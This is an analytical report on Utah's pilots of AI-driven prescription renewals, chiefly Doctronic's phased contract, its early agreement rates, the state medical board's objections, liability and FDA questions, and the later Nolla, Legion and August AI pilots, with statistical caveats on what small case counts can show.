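Each change of phase is a release gate, but the original contract sets no threshold for passing it, such as a minimum rate at which doctors agree with Doctronic's software. The contract does require Doctronic to report that rate, how often the software approves requests, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It also sets no deadline for the retrospective reviews in phase two. Delay matters because a doctor who checks a renewal the same evening can stop the patient after a pill or two, but a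 month later, the patient may have finished the bottle.

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That article describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires doctors to review every case in that phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, about two weeks before its original term ended. The office can extend the term, but there appears to be no public announcement that it has done so or that any group of medicines has reached phase two.

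### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's article and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report its main figures. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests.

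The data sheet gives two agreement rates for the recommended renewals. The first doctor to review them agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second doctor then looked at those disputed cases and usually thought the renewal was appropriate without the extra information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors approved. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

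| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renewal recommended, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated, doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 91% figure better measures what would change if the state dropped prior review. If one doctor checked each renewal in advance, about 65 of these 1,000 patients would have to supply more information before getting their medicine. Without that check, they would get it straight away. Many would be unharmed because they were already taking the drug, but a few might need the missing test.

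The 97% figure is biased upward because only the cases in which the first doctor objected went to a second doctor. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The office reports in its slides for the medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*) that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. To establish this, the office would need two doctors to independently review a random sample of all the cases.

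The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, so they had a reason to want the pilot to succeed, although the risk of a malpractice suit over a bad prescription gave them a reason to be careful. Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate if the doctors saw the software's recommendation before forming their own view. They reviewed the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about.

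The software's caution is reassuring. The office welcomed it and wrote that it was not "rushing" to make the software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That change might well be sensible, but results from the more cautious version would not show how safe the new one was.

An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the pilot. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. When doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood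 of harm to typical users.

The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. The contract requires Doctronic to report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but not to contact patients to find out how they are. A patient who bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner may go to an emergency department where the staff have never heard of Doctronic and so would not report the bleed to it.

The office also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

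### What 100, 250 or 500 cases can show

Suppose that doctors review a run of cases and find no serious errors. The 3/n rule, applied earlier to AMIE's 100 chats, gives the highest error rate that remains plausible:

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Even if phase one had no serious errors, it therefore could not rule out a rate of about one in every 83 renewals. If phase two added 1,000 cases with no serious errors, for a total of 1,250, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 417, assuming the doctors noticed every error. A statewide service could handle many thousands of renewals a year, so even that rate could harm a lot of people.

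These limits are somewhat optimistic for Doctronic because the revised rule counts prescriptions rather than patients. Matt Pavelle, another founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If 250 prescriptions come from 120 patients, they are not 250 independent tests, because a patient who forgets to mention kidney disease will probably forget it each time.

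Monthly sampling in phase three measures common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are dangerous. A random 5% sample would have only a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample would have a 41% chance. Doctors could improve these odds by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sampling the rest.

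### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board objected that the state had told it about the agreement only once the service was live. It also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, or the medicine may no longer work. Without this, the board warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

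The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that doctors still reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Pavelle also defended the pilot in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), saying that a doctor approved every prescription in the first phase.

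This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not resolve the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians made that objection more directly in a letter about the pilot. It acknowledged that doctors were then reviewing renewals, but opposed letting an AI system approve them independently. It also argued that agreement between doctors and software does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone.

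Much of the dispute is about whether renewing a prescription is paperwork or a medical decision. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, replied that renewals often require individual judgement, for example about overdue laboratory work or new drug interactions.

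The pilot's results partly support both sides. Doctronic's doctors agreed that about 19% of requests needed to go to a doctor, so a substantial minority are not routine. But the first reviewer was content to renew about 66% on the information collected. Safety depends largely on how reliably the software can tell these two groups apart.

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A patient who renews a blood pressure pill online may miss an unrelated screening test. Doctronic's limit on consecutive renewals reduces this problem, but for some patients a required visit is the obstacle the pilot is meant to remove.

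The office and the board have since formed a joint working group, which reviews new proposals before the state approves them.

### Patients' records and the riskier drugs

Critics also objected that the software could renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded much of the point in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

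The office still decided not to require access to the record. Many ordinary renewals happen without that access. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. A requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may have the most to gain. The office cited estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

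The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit. Patients could decline both, but Doctronic would have to record why.

One of the office's reasons was that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it proposed extra safeguards for drugs on the list, several of which depend on laboratory results:

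- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which reduce clotting: questions before each refill about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned procedures, with any "yes" going to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that.
- **Prednisone taken long term:** a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that.
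- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug: a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

These safeguards seem sensible, but they weaken the office's case for making records optional. If a blood thinner is safe to renew only with recent kidney results, the software needs a source for those results. The office could instead require records for these drugs and leave them optional for allergy tablets.

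### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also said that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship, and they capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office objected in its May memo that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement, for which human clinicians can face malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

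The state's contract did not take away patients' right to sue, but Doctronic could have used its own terms against them in court. In a JAMA Health Forum commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford wrote that the contract was unclear about how far Doctronic would be liable for injuries. The state's slides for the medical board, which list Mello as a member of its advisory group, include new terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

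The office also says that its agreements require companies to carry insurance for malpractice involving AI or to set aside their own funds. The original contract with Doctronic has no such requirement, so it must have been added later. The requirement is important because a start-up may run out of money.

According to the office's FAQ, there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" because a licensed doctor's name appears on it. This is true in phase one, when a doctor approves the renewal. By phase three, the named doctor may never see most renewals, and under the original contract the state will not discipline the doctor merely for being named. An injured patient might still sue the doctor, but a doctor who has not seen a case cannot prevent a mistake in it. Safety would therefore depend mainly on Doctronic and on the office's willingness to stop the pilot.

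### State waivers and federal device law

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says state officials waived both state and federal requirements, but the contract leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The office also says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical devices.

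In phase one, Doctronic could argue that its software is decision support exempt from device law, provided it meets all the criteria. In phase two, renewals reach the pharmacy before any doctor sees them, so Doctronic would lose that argument and the software would probably need FDA authorisation.

According to the Associated Press, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. This leaves Doctronic able to operate, but it is not an authorisation. The agency could change its mind, and it has not necessarily examined evidence and found the software safe. The FDA required a trial before authorising IDx-DR.

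Doctronic's main evidence before launch was much less relevant. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent care consultations, whose authors include both founders. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days.

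Federal law also requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for many drugs. Utah addresses this by keeping a doctor's name on every renewal. H.R. 238, the bill before Congress, would instead let some AI systems count as practitioners.

Utah is also considering more permanent arrangements. In one model from its slides, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then oversee it much as it oversees doctors. The FDA evaluation would fill a gap in the current pilot, in which the state supervises the service but no federal regulator has to approve the software.

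### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah expanded its AI pilots beyond prescription renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

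In the acne pilot, software from the company Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. The "hard stops" that block a prescription or send the patient to a doctor include being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, and having severe acne.

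In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Nolla can apply to move to weekly retrospective review once doctors and software agree in at least 95% of cases and the software has missed no hard stops across "hundreds of cases". In the last stage, doctors audit at least 10% of cases each month and review every case involving reported harm or a clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses autonomous prescribing and brings back full prior review.

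Two doctors should catch more mistakes than one. If each independently caught three quarters of the bad prescriptions, one in 16 would get past both, compared with one in four for a single doctor. The real gain is probably smaller, because both doctors see the same information and may be misled by the same photograph or answer.

The condition on hard stops is less strict than it looks. Suppose 500 patients use the service and 25 of them (5%) have a hard stop. Even if the software catches all 25, it could still miss up to about 12% of hard stops in the long run, because the 3/n rule applies to the 25 patients rather than the 500. Testers could estimate the miss rate more quickly by giving the software many invented patients with hard stops before it treats real ones.

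Starting a treatment normally requires more judgement than continuing one, and the state says it supervises Nolla more closely for that reason. But the risk also depends on the drug. An unsuitable acne cream will usually cause a rash that clears up when the patient stops using it, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Nolla's pilot may therefore be safer than parts of Doctronic's, even though its software makes the diagnosis.

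### Legion, August AI and the outside evaluators

Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software is not allowed to renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

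Legion has the strictest published pass marks. Doctors review the first 250 requests before a prescription is issued and must agree with the software in more than 98% of them (at most four disagreements). They review the next 1,000 after the prescription is issued and must agree in more than 99% (at most nine disagreements). After that, they review a random sample each month.

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate, by the first reviewer's count, would fail Legion's first test and fall short of Nolla's 95%. A run of 250 at that rate would contain about 22 disagreements. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the companies may count requests for more information differently. Strict targets also have a drawback when a company's own doctors do the reviewing, because frequent objections could hold up the company's progress. Legion's limits would be more convincing if independent doctors decided what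 counted as a disagreement.

August AI's pilot, one of the three that Utah added in October, also covers refills. The office says it follows the same basic sequence, in which doctors review refills first and refills go directly to the pharmacist only after the company meets its benchmarks. Expect Fitness, the third addition, offers pelvic floor therapy through a platform that screens symptoms and provides exercises but may not prescribe drugs.

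*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. According to the office, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine de-identified records of the software's decisions and test its safeguards. Evaluators will also vet new proposals before approval. The office had already started an independent review of Doctronic, which answers one of the main criticisms in the JAMA Health Forum article.

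The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals, so the evaluators will have a lot of work. Their work will be most useful if independent doctors judge a random sample of cases without seeing what the software or the company's doctors decided. That would give a fairer agreement rate than Doctronic's 91% or 97%, but it would not show what happened to the patients. To find that out, evaluators would have to contact patients after a few weeks or search hospital records, and compare these patients' outcomes with those of similar people who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor.
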